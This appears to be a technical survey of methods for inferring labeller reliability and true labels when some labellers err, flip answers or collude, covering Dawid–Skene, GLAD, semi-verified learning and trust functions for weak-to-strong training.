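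Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers and the labeller is always wrong. If each right answer has its own fixed replacement and the learner knows the list, the label provides the full 3.32 bits needed to settle the question. If the labeller picks any of the nine wrong answers at random, the label rules out only one answer and provides 0.15 bits. Labels for open questions usually provide even less. A labeller who falsely gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia rules out one city among thousands, so for most written answers the learner gains almost nothing over discounting.

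Partly regular errors fall in between, and the confusion matrix shows how much the learner can recover. Raykar and Yu point out that a labeller is worthless when all rows of the matrix are identical, because the probability of each answer then doesn't depend on the truth. The more the rows differ, the more the learner can infer from a label. Knowing the matrix requires much more information than knowing one accuracy, since a matrix for ten possible answers contains 90 independent probabilities.

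### Errors that are not independent

The weights also overstate the value of C's label if C's errors depend on another labeller's. Suppose C always reports the opposite of A's label. C's accuracy is still 10%, but inverting C's label only reproduces A's, so the learner counts A twice. When A says yes and B and C say no, the probability of yes is 0.69, the same as without C's label, but the formula gives 0.95.

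Shapley and Grofman describe a case in which one of three voters is certain to be wrong, perhaps because an opponent has bribed or deceived that voter, and nobody knows which one. The other two are each right with probability r, independently. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. With r = 0.9, a majority vote is right 81% of the time. A rule that follows the majority when the voters split but reverses a unanimous vote is right 82% of the time, and no set of weights can reproduce it.

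When votes are dependent only within groups, Shapley and Grofman suggest finding the best rule inside each group and then treating the group as a single voter with its own accuracy. If C copies A, the two would form one such group, with an accuracy of 90% and a weight of 2.20.

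## Inferring who is reliable from the labels alone

The best weights for A, B and C depend on their accuracies, which a learner usually doesn't know. The learner can still estimate these accuracies without knowing any right answers, because labellers who are usually right agree with each other more often than chance, and a labeller who flips the labels disagrees with them more often than chance.

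### Reliability from agreement

We code every "yes" as +1 and every "no" as −1, and define each labeller's reliability as a = 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the labeller is right. Reliability is 1 for a labeller who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who always flips. Labeller A has a reliability of 0.8, B has 0.6 and C has −0.8. As before, we assume that "yes" and "no" are each the correct answer half the time and that the labellers err independently.

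Each label is the right answer times +1 if the labeller is right, or times −1 if the labeller is wrong. That second factor averages a. If we multiply two labellers' answers to the same question, the right answer cancels, because 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1) are both 1. Only the two factors remain, and because they are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages:

average of (xᵢxⱼ) = aᵢaⱼ

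The learner can measure the left side without knowing the correct answers, because it is the share of questions on which the two labellers agree minus the share on which they disagree.

| Pair | Agree on | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 18% | −0.64 |
| B and C | 26% | −0.48 |

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, get back from these products to the individual labellers. To find A's reliability, multiply the two products that involve A and divide by the one that doesn't:

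a_A² = (0.48 × −0.64) / (−0.48) = 0.64

so the size of A's reliability is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.6 for B and 0.8 for C. With more than three labellers, their method measures each one against the most strongly correlated pair among the others.

Two labellers are not enough to determine each one's accuracy, because A and B alone provide only one product, 0.48, which fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 80% and 90%, or 100% and 74%. Adding C makes it possible to separate A's accuracy from B's, even though C lies, because C regularly disagrees with both of them. A third labeller who guesses would not help, since every product with a guesser is zero.

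### The sign ambiguity

The calculation gives the square of each reliability, so it loses the sign. The products show that A's and B's reliabilities have the same sign and C's has the opposite sign, so either A and B are honest and C flips, or A and B flip and C is honest. In the second case the reliabilities are −0.8, −0.6 and 0.8, and all three products are the same as before.

The two explanations also predict the same frequency for every combination of answers. The table lists the four combinations in which A says yes. The other four are the same combinations with yes and no swapped.

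| A, B, C say | Share of questions | "Yes" is right, if C flips | "Yes" is right, if A and B flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no | 32.5% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| yes, no, no | 8.5% | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| yes, yes, yes | 4.5% | 80% | 20% |
| yes, no, yes | 4.5% | 20% | 80% |

More labels make the learner more certain of the second column, but they don't help it choose between the last two. If it chooses wrongly, it gets 95.4% of the questions wrong instead of 95.4% right.

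With more than two possible answers, any consistent renaming of the answers explains the labels equally well, so three answers allow six explanations. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often choose among these explanations by assuming that every labeller is more likely to give the right answer than any wrong one. That assumption rules out flippers.

### What can settle the sign

The usual remedy is to assume an honest majority. Bonald and Combes require the reliabilities to sum to more than zero, which means the average accuracy is above 50%. The learner can then find the sign of each labeller's reliability by adding its square to its products with the other labellers' reliabilities. This total equals the labeller's reliability times the sum of everyone's, so it has the same sign as the labeller's reliability. The totals are 0.48 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.64 − 0.64 − 0.48 = −0.48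 for C, so C is the flipper.

This condition depends on total reliability, so having a majority of honest labellers does not guarantee it. If A and B were each right only 60% of the time, their reliabilities would be 0.2 each and C's would be −0.8. The total would be −0.4, and the rule would pick the wrong explanation. The sign of the total is also hard to determine when the total is close to zero. Bonald and Combes prove that, for any method, the number of questions needed to determine the sign grows with one over the square of the total, so halving the total quadruples the number.

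Knowing how often each answer is right can also show which labellers flip. If "yes" is right on 30% of questions and C flips, then A says yes on 34% of them, B on 38% and C on 66%. If A and B flipped instead, the same rates would require "yes" to be right on 70%, which the learner knows is false. But the learner must know which answer is more often right. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, estimate the frequency from the labels themselves, and their equation always has two solutions that add up to 100%, here 30% and 70%.

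The clue also gets weaker as the correct answers approach an even split. If "yes" is right on 48% of questions, A says yes on 48.4% and C on 51.6%, and detecting the difference reliably would take thousands of questions. The clue depends, too, on labellers erring equally often on both answers. Otherwise, an honest labeller who says yes too readily could be mistaken for a flipper.

Knowing whether a single labeller is reliable is enough too. If the learner knows that A is right more often than not, then B, who usually agrees with A, must be honest, and C must be flipping. A few trusted labels are also enough, because the learner can use them to check directly who is right on those questions.

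### Dawid–Skene, step by step

The triangle calculation compares labellers in pairs and gives each a single accuracy. Dawid and Skene's method uses all the answers together and estimates a full confusion matrix for each labeller. It has to deal with a circular problem, since scoring the labellers requires the right answers, and working out the right answers requires the scores. Their solution, expectation–maximisation (EM), starts from a guess and alternates between the two:

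1. For each question n, give every possible answer k a probability qₙ(k), usually its share of the votes.
2. Score the labellers as if these probabilities were fractions of right answers. A question that is 70% likely to be a "yes" counts as 0.7 of a yes question and 0.3 of a no question. For each labeller m, the probability of answering j when the truth is k is

   M(j | k) = (sum of qₙ(k) over questions that m answered with j) / (sum of qₙ(k) over all questions that m answered)

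The average of qₙ(k) over all questions gives d(k), the estimated frequency of answer k.
3. Use Bayes' rule to recompute the answer probabilities. For each k, multiply d(k) by M(j | k) for every labeller who answered the question, where j is that labeller's answer. Then scale the results to add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

No round lowers the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the labels the learner actually received. For A, B and C, with one accuracy each and balanced answers, the estimates develop like this:

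| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against the majority vote | 83% | 91% | 35% |
| 1 | 83% | 89% | 20% |
| 2 | 86% | 86% | 15% |
| 3 | 88% | 83% | 12% |
| 4 | 89% | 81% | 11% |
| Limit | 90% | 80% | 10% |

At first B looks better than A, because C decides the vote when A and B disagree, and C agrees with B more often than with A. But C's score is below 50%, so the next round gives C's labels a negative weight. This moves the answers to the disputed questions toward A's, which lowers C's score further and makes its weight more negative. Once the weights converge, the learner gets 95.4% of the questions right, compared with 74.6% for the majority vote it started from.

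The gains are smaller on real data. Ibrahim and colleagues report that, on three datasets labelled on Mechanical Turk, Dawid–Skene cut the error rate from 34.9% to 30.0% for text retrieval, from 21.3% to 12.0% for a bird dataset, and from 10.3% to 7.3% for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Dawid and Skene described EM as "slow but sure". *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) found that on one dataset EM's answers were still changing after 100 rounds, while the paper's own faster version settled within ten. EM is not always sure, because it can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Gao and Zhou point out that this can happen when an accuracy estimate reaches exactly 0 or 1, because it then stays there whatever the labels show. They therefore keep all estimates slightly away from 0 and 1.

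*Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (2024) describes a simpler version of EM that gives each labeller a single accuracy and treats all wrong answers as equally likely. With more than two possible answers, this version could be used to detect that a labeller is nearly always wrong, but finding the rule behind the flips would require the full confusion matrix.

Developers also use Dawid–Skene to combine labels from language models. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did this with only two models. Without a third labeller, the labels alone can't determine how accurate each model is, so the study started EM from 400 human labels and set its priors, the assumptions made before seeing the data, to favour accurate labellers.

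### Why the starting point decides

The two mirror-image solutions have the same likelihood, so the starting point determines which one EM reaches. If every question starts at 50% yes and 50% no, every labeller scores 50%, Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities unchanged, and EM stays where it started. *Fast Dawid-Skene* recommends starting from the majority vote for this reason. The vote pushes EM toward one of the two solutions by assuming an honest majority.

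Suppose B is replaced by D, a flipper who is right only 20% of the time, alongside A, who is right 90% of the time, and C, who is right 10% of the time. C and D agree on 74% of questions and both usually disagree with A, so the labels look exactly like those of two honest labellers and one flipper. EM goes through the same rounds as in the table, with C in A's place, D in B's and A in C's. It estimates that C is right 90% of the time, D 80% and A 10%.

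The majority vote was right on 25.4% of the questions, and EM lowered this to 4.6%. EM makes the labels more consistent, which improves accuracy when the vote is mostly right and reduces it when the vote is mostly wrong. The learner gets no warning, because the model fits perfectly and its stated confidence is as high as in the honest case.

Starting EM from the majority vote can lead to a different solution than assuming that the labellers' average accuracy is above 50%. If A and B are right 60% of the time and C is right 10% of the time, the average is 43%, so the averaging rule chooses the reversed solution. EM started from the vote slowly reaches the correct solution, although the vote is right on only 41% of the questions. A and B start with higher scores than C because they are on the same side and outnumber it, even though both are weak.

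Even a large majority of labellers who guess doesn't mislead EM in this way. Gao and Zhou study a crowd in which a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses by tossing a coin. Majority vote works well only if the number of experts is much larger than the square root of the number of labellers. With 100 experts among 10,000 labellers, it gets about 16% of the questions wrong, and with far fewer experts it is little better than guessing. Given enough questions, Dawid–Skene identifies the experts, and its error rate falls exponentially with the number of experts. The honest-majority condition therefore requires reliable labellers to outweigh the flippers, but they don't have to outweigh the guessers.

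### Training the classifier at the same time

Dawid–Skene doesn't look at the questions themselves. Raykar and colleagues brought the content of each question into the calculation. In their method, the classifier's prediction for each example takes the place of d(k), the overall frequency of the answer:

ln(odds of yes) = classifier's log-odds + weighted labels

The classifier's prediction counts as one more vote on every example. In each round, the learner scores the labellers, trains the classifier on the current probabilities, and then combines the classifier's predictions with the labels to get new probabilities. Raykar and colleagues also describe how to train a classifier that accepts only definite labels. An example with an 80% chance of being malignant goes into the training data ten times, eight times as malignant and twice as benign.

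Training everything together worked better than estimating the labels first and then training a classifier on them. On the mammogram data with simulated radiologists, the joint method scored 0.905 out of 1 for the classifier and 0.972 for the estimated labels. The two-stage method scored 0.884 and 0.921. In another simulation, with one expert and seven novices, the joint method's estimated labels scored 0.967, compared with 0.872 for the majority vote.

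Training a classifier only on these labels doesn't remove the sign ambiguity. If we reverse the classifier, the answers and every labeller's honesty, the model fits the labels as well as before. Raykar and colleagues also start from the majority vote, so a flipping majority would mislead their method too. They let the user set a prior for a particular expert, which can settle the sign if that expert is reliable.

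### GLAD: skill, difficulty and negative skill

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced a model called GLAD that estimates how hard each question is as well as how good each labeller is. The probability that labeller i answers question j correctly is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

where α is the labeller's skill and β, which is always positive, is the easiness of the question. A labeller with α = 2.2 is right 90% of the time on a question with β = 1, 63% on a harder one with β = 0.25, and nearly always on a very easy one. Zero skill means guessing. Negative skill means that the labeller can tell the answers apart but reverses them, "either maliciously or because of a consistent misunderstanding". With α = −2.2 the accuracies are 10% and 37%. GLAD therefore expects a flipper to be most consistent on easy questions, where it knows the answer.

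GLAD estimates all these numbers with EM, so it has the same two mirror-image solutions, and its prior determines which is more probable. Whitehill and colleagues give skill a normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so each labeller has about a one in six prior probability of negative skill. Reversing the signs of all the skills divides the prior probability by e^(2 × sum of the skills). For A, B and C on questions with β = 1, the skills are 2.20, 1.39 and −2.20, and the correct explanation is 16 times as probable as its mirror image. Adding a second flipper like C would make the sum negative, and the wrong explanation would then be about five times as probable as the correct one.

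They also report that EM's starting point hardly matters. Over 50 random starts, the share of correct labels averaged 85.74%, with a standard deviation of only 0.024%. But they drew every labeller's starting skill from between 0 and 4, so no run began by treating a labeller as a flipper, and the test doesn't show what EM would do from such a start.

GLAD clearly does better when questions differ in difficulty. In one simulation, half the images were easy, and every labeller got those right. On the hard half, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and the majority vote 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1, but the results fit only the reverse, because the majority vote would almost never be wrong if 48 of 50 labellers were good.

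Dawid–Skene did worse because it averages each labeller's accuracy over the two halves. A bad labeller is right 77% of the time overall and gets a weight of 1.2, but is nearly guessing on the hard images and should get 0.16 there. Many bad labellers with inflated weights can then outvote the few good ones on those images. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends Dawid–Skene with separate terms for how hard an item is, how well it separates good labellers from bad ones, and how easily someone can guess it.

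A single difficulty scale doesn't help when labellers know different things. In an example from Gao and Zhou, half of the labellers are right 80% of the time on common questions and guess on rare ones, and the other half do the reverse. If 100 of 10,000 questions are rare, the second group looks like it is guessing, so Dawid–Skene gives most of the weight to the first group, even on the rare questions, where the first group is guessing. Gao and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 30%, Dawid–Skene makes at least one error for every eight rare questions. The majority vote's error rate falls exponentially as labellers are added, because it still counts the second group's votes equally. The same weakness in Dawid–Skene would help a labeller who lies only on a rare topic.

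*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) applies GLAD's idea of signed skill to preference labels. It learns a reliability between −1 and 1 for each worker, together with the reward scores.

### Simulations with hostile labellers

Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles, which 20 Mechanical Turk workers had sorted into smiles of enjoyment and social smiles. Two certified experts supplied the true labels. GLAD matched the experts' labels on 78.1% of the photographs, compared with 71.9% for the majority vote. When the researchers added up to 750 labels from simulated adversaries, the majority vote's accuracy fell steeply, while GLAD identified the adversaries, flipped their labels and lost little accuracy. However, the added labels made up at most 17% of the total, so honest labels were always a large majority.

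*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated 40 ordinary workers and 5 experts, then added up to 40 adversaries. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until adversaries made up around 35% of the pool. Weighted voting did worse than plain voting once adversaries reached about 30%. The probabilistic methods' results also varied much more from run to run as adversaries joined, possibly because some runs settled on the reversed solution, although adversaries never outnumbered the other labellers.

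*Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues, 2016) tests a model that lets each labeller's accuracy vary with the content of the example. The tests used 75 breast-cancer cases labelled by three doctors, 1,057 passages from medical records labelled by non-experts, and standard datasets with simulated labellers. To these the researchers added one to nine adversaries, who took the true label and flipped it with a set probability. In some of the simulations, flippers became the majority. The model's performance fell considerably only when a large proportion of the labellers flipped consistently, as the sign ambiguity would suggest.

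Subramanian and colleagues also propose a score for finding adversaries, which measures how hard it is to predict a labeller's answers from everyone else's. Honest labellers' scores stayed fairly constant as adversaries joined, while adversaries' scores peaked at a flip rate of 50% and fell symmetrically on either side. A labeller who always flips is as predictable as one who never does, so both get the same low score and look trustworthy. The score is good at finding guessers, but a developer who used it alone to screen for liars would miss the most consistent ones.

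### Too few shared questions

Methods that work from labels alone all need labellers to answer some of the same questions. If each labeller answers one question in ten, chosen at random, two labellers share only one in a hundred on average. Bonald and Combes show that the number of questions required grows as the inverse square of the fraction each labeller answers, so halving that fraction quadruples the number required.

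Small overlaps also make the triangle calculation unstable. If A, B and C shared only 25 questions, the measured product for B and C could easily be −0.30 instead of −0.48, a deviation of about one standard error. The square of A's reliability would then come out at 1.02, above the maximum possible value of 1. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) handles incomplete data by placing each labeller in several groups of three and estimating an error rate from each group. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) uses statistics on pairs of labellers, because reliable estimates of three-way statistics normally require a large number of answers. According to the paper, pairs are enough when, for example, every possible answer has a labeller who almost always recognises it.

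Ignoring missing labels can make a method much less accurate. One method that Ibrahim and colleagues compare assumes that every labeller has answered every question. In the dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, 164 people judged 800 sentence pairs, and 94% of the possible labels are missing. The method got 49.1% of the answers wrong, hardly better than tossing a coin, while a version adapted to missing labels got 9.0% wrong.

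When each question goes to a single labeller, as often happens when a developer buys fine-tuning data, Dawid–Skene cannot estimate reliability because there is no agreement between labellers to measure. A joint method like that of Raykar and colleagues can still compare each labeller's answers with what the classifier has learned from the others, provided that the classifier can learn a general rule and the labellers cover similar questions.

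### Errors that go together

The methods so far assume that labellers err independently. When labellers share mistakes, these methods treat the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose A, who is right 90% of the time, works alongside two language models, E and F. Each model is right 70% of the time, and they always give the same answer because they are near copies. The product for E and F is 1, whereas independent errors would make it 0.16. The triangle calculation then rates E and F as perfect and A as right only 66% of the time. A learner using these ratings would follow E and F and ignore A, the most accurate of the three.

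Perfect copies are an extreme case, but AI labellers share many errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts as causes. Correlated errors can make a panel of nine models only about as informative as two independent votes (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026).

One remedy is to treat each group of labellers whose answers are correlated as a single voter, much as Shapley and Grofman suggested. In a simulation by Ibrahim and colleagues with 80 labellers in four groups, accounting for the groups made both the majority vote and Dawid–Skene more accurate. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation* argues that AI judges rarely fall into neat groups. A judge may share training data with a second judge and a prompt with a third, so any grouping leaves some correlations between groups,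 and the learner still counts some of the agreement twice. Labellers who collude can create such correlations on purpose, and a method that assumes independence would rate them as more reliable because they agree.

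## Using a few trusted labels to settle who is lying

Trusted labels, confirmed by an expert, a biopsy or a calculation, let a learner compare labellers with the truth instead of with each other. With only a few trusted labels, the learner can tell which of two opposed groups is honest and detect labellers who look reliable only because they make the same errors as each other.

### Three checked answers

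Suppose a developer knows that C is either honest and right 90% of the time, or a flipper and right 10% of the time. The developer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that C is honest. A flipper is nine times as likely as an honest labeller to get a question wrong, so by Bayes' rule each wrong answer divides the odds of honesty by nine, and each right answer multiplies them by nine.

| Checked answers | Odds that C is honest | Probability that C is honest | Best treatment of C |
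|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 80% | Trust |
| One, wrong | 4 to 9 | 31% | Discount |
| Two, both wrong | 4 to 81 | 4.7% | Invert |
| Three, all wrong | 4 to 729 | 0.5% | Invert |

The last column is for a learner that also has A and B. Inverting C's labels helps this learner once it is more than 74% sure that C is a flipper. Two wrong answers from C are enough to make it that sure, even though the developer began by trusting C.

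The calculation is decisive partly because it allows only two kinds of labeller. If C might also be guessing, and the developer considers guessing as likely as flipping, three wrong answers leave a 0.5% chance that C is honest, a 15% chance that C is guessing and an 85% chance that C is flipping. Three more wrong answers reduce the chance of guessing to 3%. Ruling out honesty takes fewer checks than ruling out guessing, because a wrong answer is nine times as likely from a flipper as from an honest labeller, but only 1.8 times as likely from a flipper as from a guesser. A developer with very few trusted labels may therefore know that C shouldn't be trusted before knowing whether to discount or invert C's labels.

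The trusted labels also have to be accurate. If they are only 90% accurate, with errors independent of C's, an honest C disagrees with them 18% of the time and a flipper disagrees 82% of the time. After three disagreements, there is still a 4% chance that C is honest, about seven times the chance with perfect trusted labels.

### Learning about the world and the source together

*Mechanisms of mistrust* (Schulz, Streicher and colleagues, 2025) describes a learner that uses a source while still working out how reliable it is. In the paper's example, a news station's panel of five experts reports which of two policies, blue or green, is better. The learner doesn't know b, the probability that an expert endorses blue when blue is better, or g, the probability that an expert endorses green when green is better. It starts with a belief about how plausible each pair of values is.

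When a report arrives, the learner works out how likely blue is to be better under every possible pair (b, g), and averages the results according to how well each pair explains what it has seen. Feedback about the true answer then changes the belief about the source:

new belief in (b, g) ∝ old belief in (b, g) × Σₛ P(report | s, b, g) × P(feedback | s)

The sum runs over the two possible states of the world, s, which are equally likely beforehand. If the feedback reveals the truth, only one state remains in the sum, and the learner evaluates the source by counting its right and wrong endorsements. If the feedback is only a clue, both states remain, each weighted by how well it fits the clue. A learner can therefore evaluate a source without ever knowing the right answer for certain, as long as it has some evidence that doesn't come from the source.

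### How people handle a lying source

Schulz and colleagues tested whether people learn in this way. Participants met four stations, one after another, and knew only that stations could differ in how informative or biased they were. Each expert was right 75% of the time at the helpful station, 50% at the random station and 25% at the opposite station. The fourth station was biased towards blue. When the blue policy was better, its experts endorsed it 90% of the time, but when the green policy was better, they endorsed it only 50% of the time. Participants saw 28 reports from each station and rated their confidence in blue or green for each one. They then judged six more reports without feedback, one for each possible number of blue endorsements.

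In the first experiment, 123 American adults saw the right answer after every report. With the opposite station, they did no better than chance over the first seven reports, but by the end they had, on average, learned to invert its reports and were almost as accurate as with the helpful station.

The 111 participants in the second experiment never saw the right answer. After each report, they saw the verdicts of an independent panel of five experts. They knew that each expert was right 75% of the time, which makes a majority of the panel right about 90% of the time. When they judged from the opposite station's reports alone, they did worse than chance in the first half of the learning phase and only reached chance level in the second, so they spent most of the phase learning to stop believing the station. On the final six reports, they inverted its endorsements on average, but much more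 weakly than they followed the helpful station's.

The ideal Bayesian learner, starting with no opinion about any source, did almost as well with the noisy panel as with full feedback, and it was already highly accurate by the halfway point. Both experiments therefore gave people enough information to judge the sources, but people used much less of it when the feedback was uncertain. One reason is their initial trust in the sources. Schulz and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to each person's answers and estimated that participants initially expected a source to be right about 60% of the time with full feedback and 68% with the noisy panel. The researchers suggest that this trust is useful where most sources are honest, and that people may rely on it more when learning is hard.

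Few participants learned the slant of the station that favoured blue. When three of its five experts endorse blue, the chance that blue is better is only 19%, because such a weak endorsement from a station that leans towards blue is evidence for green. Participants were close to undecided in that case, even with full feedback. Learning a slanted source means learning two separate error rates, rather than the single habit of a flipper.

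Participants also separated trust from usefulness. They rated the opposite station the least trustworthy of the four, but it was the only one they rated higher for improving their decisions than for trustworthiness.

These participants had to discover how reliable each source was. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026) instead told their 204 participants in advance. The participants chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. They never saw whether they had won. One of three computer agents reported the result, and participants knew that these agents were truthful 100%, 75% and 50% of the time.

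People learned more from the more truthful agents, as Bayes' rule requires. But they also learned from the agent that lied half the time, whose reports contain no information, and this lowered their accuracy. They learned more from the fully truthful agent than the Bayesian model predicted, especially just after hearing from a less truthful one. In a smaller study with 104 people, the agent that lied half the time had no detectable effect. That study was easier because people saw one pair of machines at a time instead of three, so mental load may explain the difference.

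How far this departs from Bayesian learning is debatable. A non-Bayesian model with a separate learning rate for each agent fitted 71% of participants better than a Bayesian model that assumed people accepted the agents' stated truthfulness. But it fitted only 54% of participants better than a Bayesian model that allowed people to misjudge the two lying agents, which is no clear advantage. One reviewer, in comments published with *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, objects that the Bayesian models were simple while the rival models came in several versions, each adapted to a possible bias. Vidal-Perez and colleagues also report that people learned more from good news than from bad, but another reviewer thinks the evidence is too weak to show that unreliable sources strengthen this tendency.

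No agent in that study lied more than half the time, so the study tests whether people discount unreliable sources, not whether they invert what those sources report. People who knew a source was worthless still let it influence them, which suggests that knowing a labeller's accuracy doesn't guarantee using that knowledge correctly.

### When most of the crowd is untrusted

Learning from many labellers is harder when most of them are hostile and can coordinate. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) assumes only that a fraction α of the data is honest. The rest can be anything, including data that an adversary chose after seeing the honest part. If α is one half or less, the adversary can build a false dataset that looks just as honest as the real one but leads to a different answer, so no method can reliably return a single correct answer.

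A method can still return a short list of answers. Charikar and colleagues call a problem list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can produce at most m answers, at least one of which is within a stated error of the truth. This is possible because false data that resemble the honest data can shift the answer only a little, while false data that differ a lot form a separate cluster. The honest data make up a fraction α of the total, so only about 1/α clusters can be as large as the honest one.

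Their exact guarantee for estimating an average applies when the honest data have d dimensions and a variance of at most σ² in every direction. Given at least d/α data points, the algorithm returns a number of candidates proportional to 1/α, and with high probability the best of them lies within a distance of

constant × σ × √(log(2/α) / α)

from the true average. Reducing the honest share from 50% to 20% roughly doubles this bound. If at least 51% of the data is honest, one candidate is enough.

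The learner then uses the trusted data to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues call this setting semi-verified learning. The learner has the large untrusted dataset and k data points that it knows to be genuine. Picking the right one of m candidates takes a number of trusted points proportional to log m, so squaring the length of the list only doubles the number needed. For A, B and C, the sign ambiguity leaves two candidates.

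The guaranteed bound on the error doesn't shrink to zero however much data the learner collects, because the amount of bad data from the adversary grows too. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) gives the first guarantees of a small error in this setting, for data that follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, which also apply to learning with very few trusted points. For training a yes/no classifier, Charikar and colleagues admit that their general bound is "essentially vacuous", because a classifier that assigns every answer a probability of one half already satisfies it.

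*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that a learner can train an accurate classifier when, say, 80% of the workers are adversarial, by asking an expert who is always right a constant number of questions. The learner also needs only a constant multiple of the labels it would need from a perfect crowd.

### A number of checks that doesn't grow with the crowd

Real labellers answer only a few questions each, so two of them may have none in common. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) consider a manager who wants to find the best βn of n items, such as essays in an online course where students grade each other. The manager can rate a few items personally and also has ratings from n workers. At least αn workers are reliable, meaning their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The others may collude,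 and may know exactly how the reliable workers behave.

Their method has three steps:

1. Give every worker a complete list of the best items, including items that the worker never rated, by filling in the gaps from the ratings of everyone else. The lists have to be simple as a group, in the sense that a few underlying patterns explain most of them. Reliable workers agree about which items are best, so they share one pattern.
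2. Compare each worker's list with the manager's own ratings, and keep the αn workers whose lists score best.
3. Average those lists and turn the result into a final selection.

With 99% probability, the average quality of the selected items is within ε of the best possible, provided that

ratings per worker ≥ constant × 1 / (β α³ ε⁴)

ratings by the manager ≥ constant × log(1 / (αβε)) / (β ε²)

Neither number depends on n, so the manager has no more to check with a million workers than with a thousand. The manager must check some items when reliable workers are a minority, because dishonest workers could copy the reliable workers' behaviour with the items shuffled. Steinhardt and colleagues also show that the manager's work is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β.

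Suppose 20% of workers are reliable, the manager wants the better half of the items, and ε is 0.1. Leaving out the unknown constants, the manager has to rate about 900 items and each worker 2.5 million. Steinhardt and colleagues say the workers' figure is probably far from optimal, and they hope for a formula that would give about 800 here. Their theorem shows that the amount of checking can stay small as a crowd grows, but it can't be used to decide how many labels to buy.

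*A Data Prism* (2017) proves a similar result for yes/no facts. A fraction α of the workers report each fact correctly with high probability, the others report whatever they like, and the learner sees the truth about k randomly chosen facts. The necessary k depends on α and the accuracy the learner wants, but not on the total number of facts.

### Measuring a source against a reference set

The semi-verified methods use trusted data to choose between explanations of the whole dataset. A developer can also use them to give each source a grade. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) measure the distance between each source and a small trusted reference set. They look for the classifier whose error rate on the source's labels differs most from its error rate on the reference labels, and that difference is the distance. Each source i, with mᵢ labels, then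 gets a weight wᵢ. The weights are zero or more, add up to one, and minimise

Σ wᵢ × distanceᵢ + λ √(Σ wᵢ² / mᵢ)

The first term favours sources close to the reference set. The second favours spreading the weight over many labels, which averages out random errors. λ sets the balance between the two.

Labellers don't need to have answered the trusted questions, because the method uses a classifier to compare their labels with the trusted ones. If the labellers answer similar questions and a classifier can learn the right answers, a labeller with accuracy p has a distance of 1 − p. The distance is 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.9 for C and 0.5 for a guesser. The method therefore ranks C below a guesser, although C's labels carry as much information as A's. Because weights can't be negative, the method can discount C's labels but can't invert them.

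In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise* (2018), Hendrycks and colleagues describe an earlier method that can invert systematically flipped labels. They first train a classifier on the untrusted labels, so that it predicts what the untrusted source would answer, errors included. They run it on the trusted examples and average its predictions separately for each right answer. These averages estimate the source's confusion matrix. They then train a second classifier to predict the right answers, passing its predictions through this matrix before comparing them with the untrusted labels.

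If the model assigns yes a probability of s, the matrix for C gives a probability of 0.1s + 0.9(1 − s) that C will say yes. When C says yes, lowering s reduces the training loss, so the correction inverts C's labels. This works only if the developer estimates a separate matrix for C, since a single matrix for the whole pool would average C's record with A's and B's.

### Trust functions for a weaker teacher

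Both of those methods grade a whole source, or its answers to one kind of question. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead grade each label separately. They study weak-to-strong generalisation, the problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The problem matters when nobody can reliably label the strong model's hardest tasks.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small neural network as their trust function. It reads the weak model's internal state at the last token of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. They train it on questions with known answers, apply it to new questions without known answers, and then train the strong model on only the highest-scoring labels.

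The known answers can come from a different question set, as long as the format is the same. For general knowledge, the trust function learned from one multiple-choice test and scored labels for five others. For mathematics, it learned from easier problems than those it later scored. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for three of the model pairs after training on randomly chosen weak labels, on the labels that the trust function selected, and on the same number of correct labels.

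| Task | Weak model (accuracy) | Strong model | No training | Random weak labels | Selected weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | OLMo2-1B (43.1) | OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B (52.6) | Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B (4.3) | Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |

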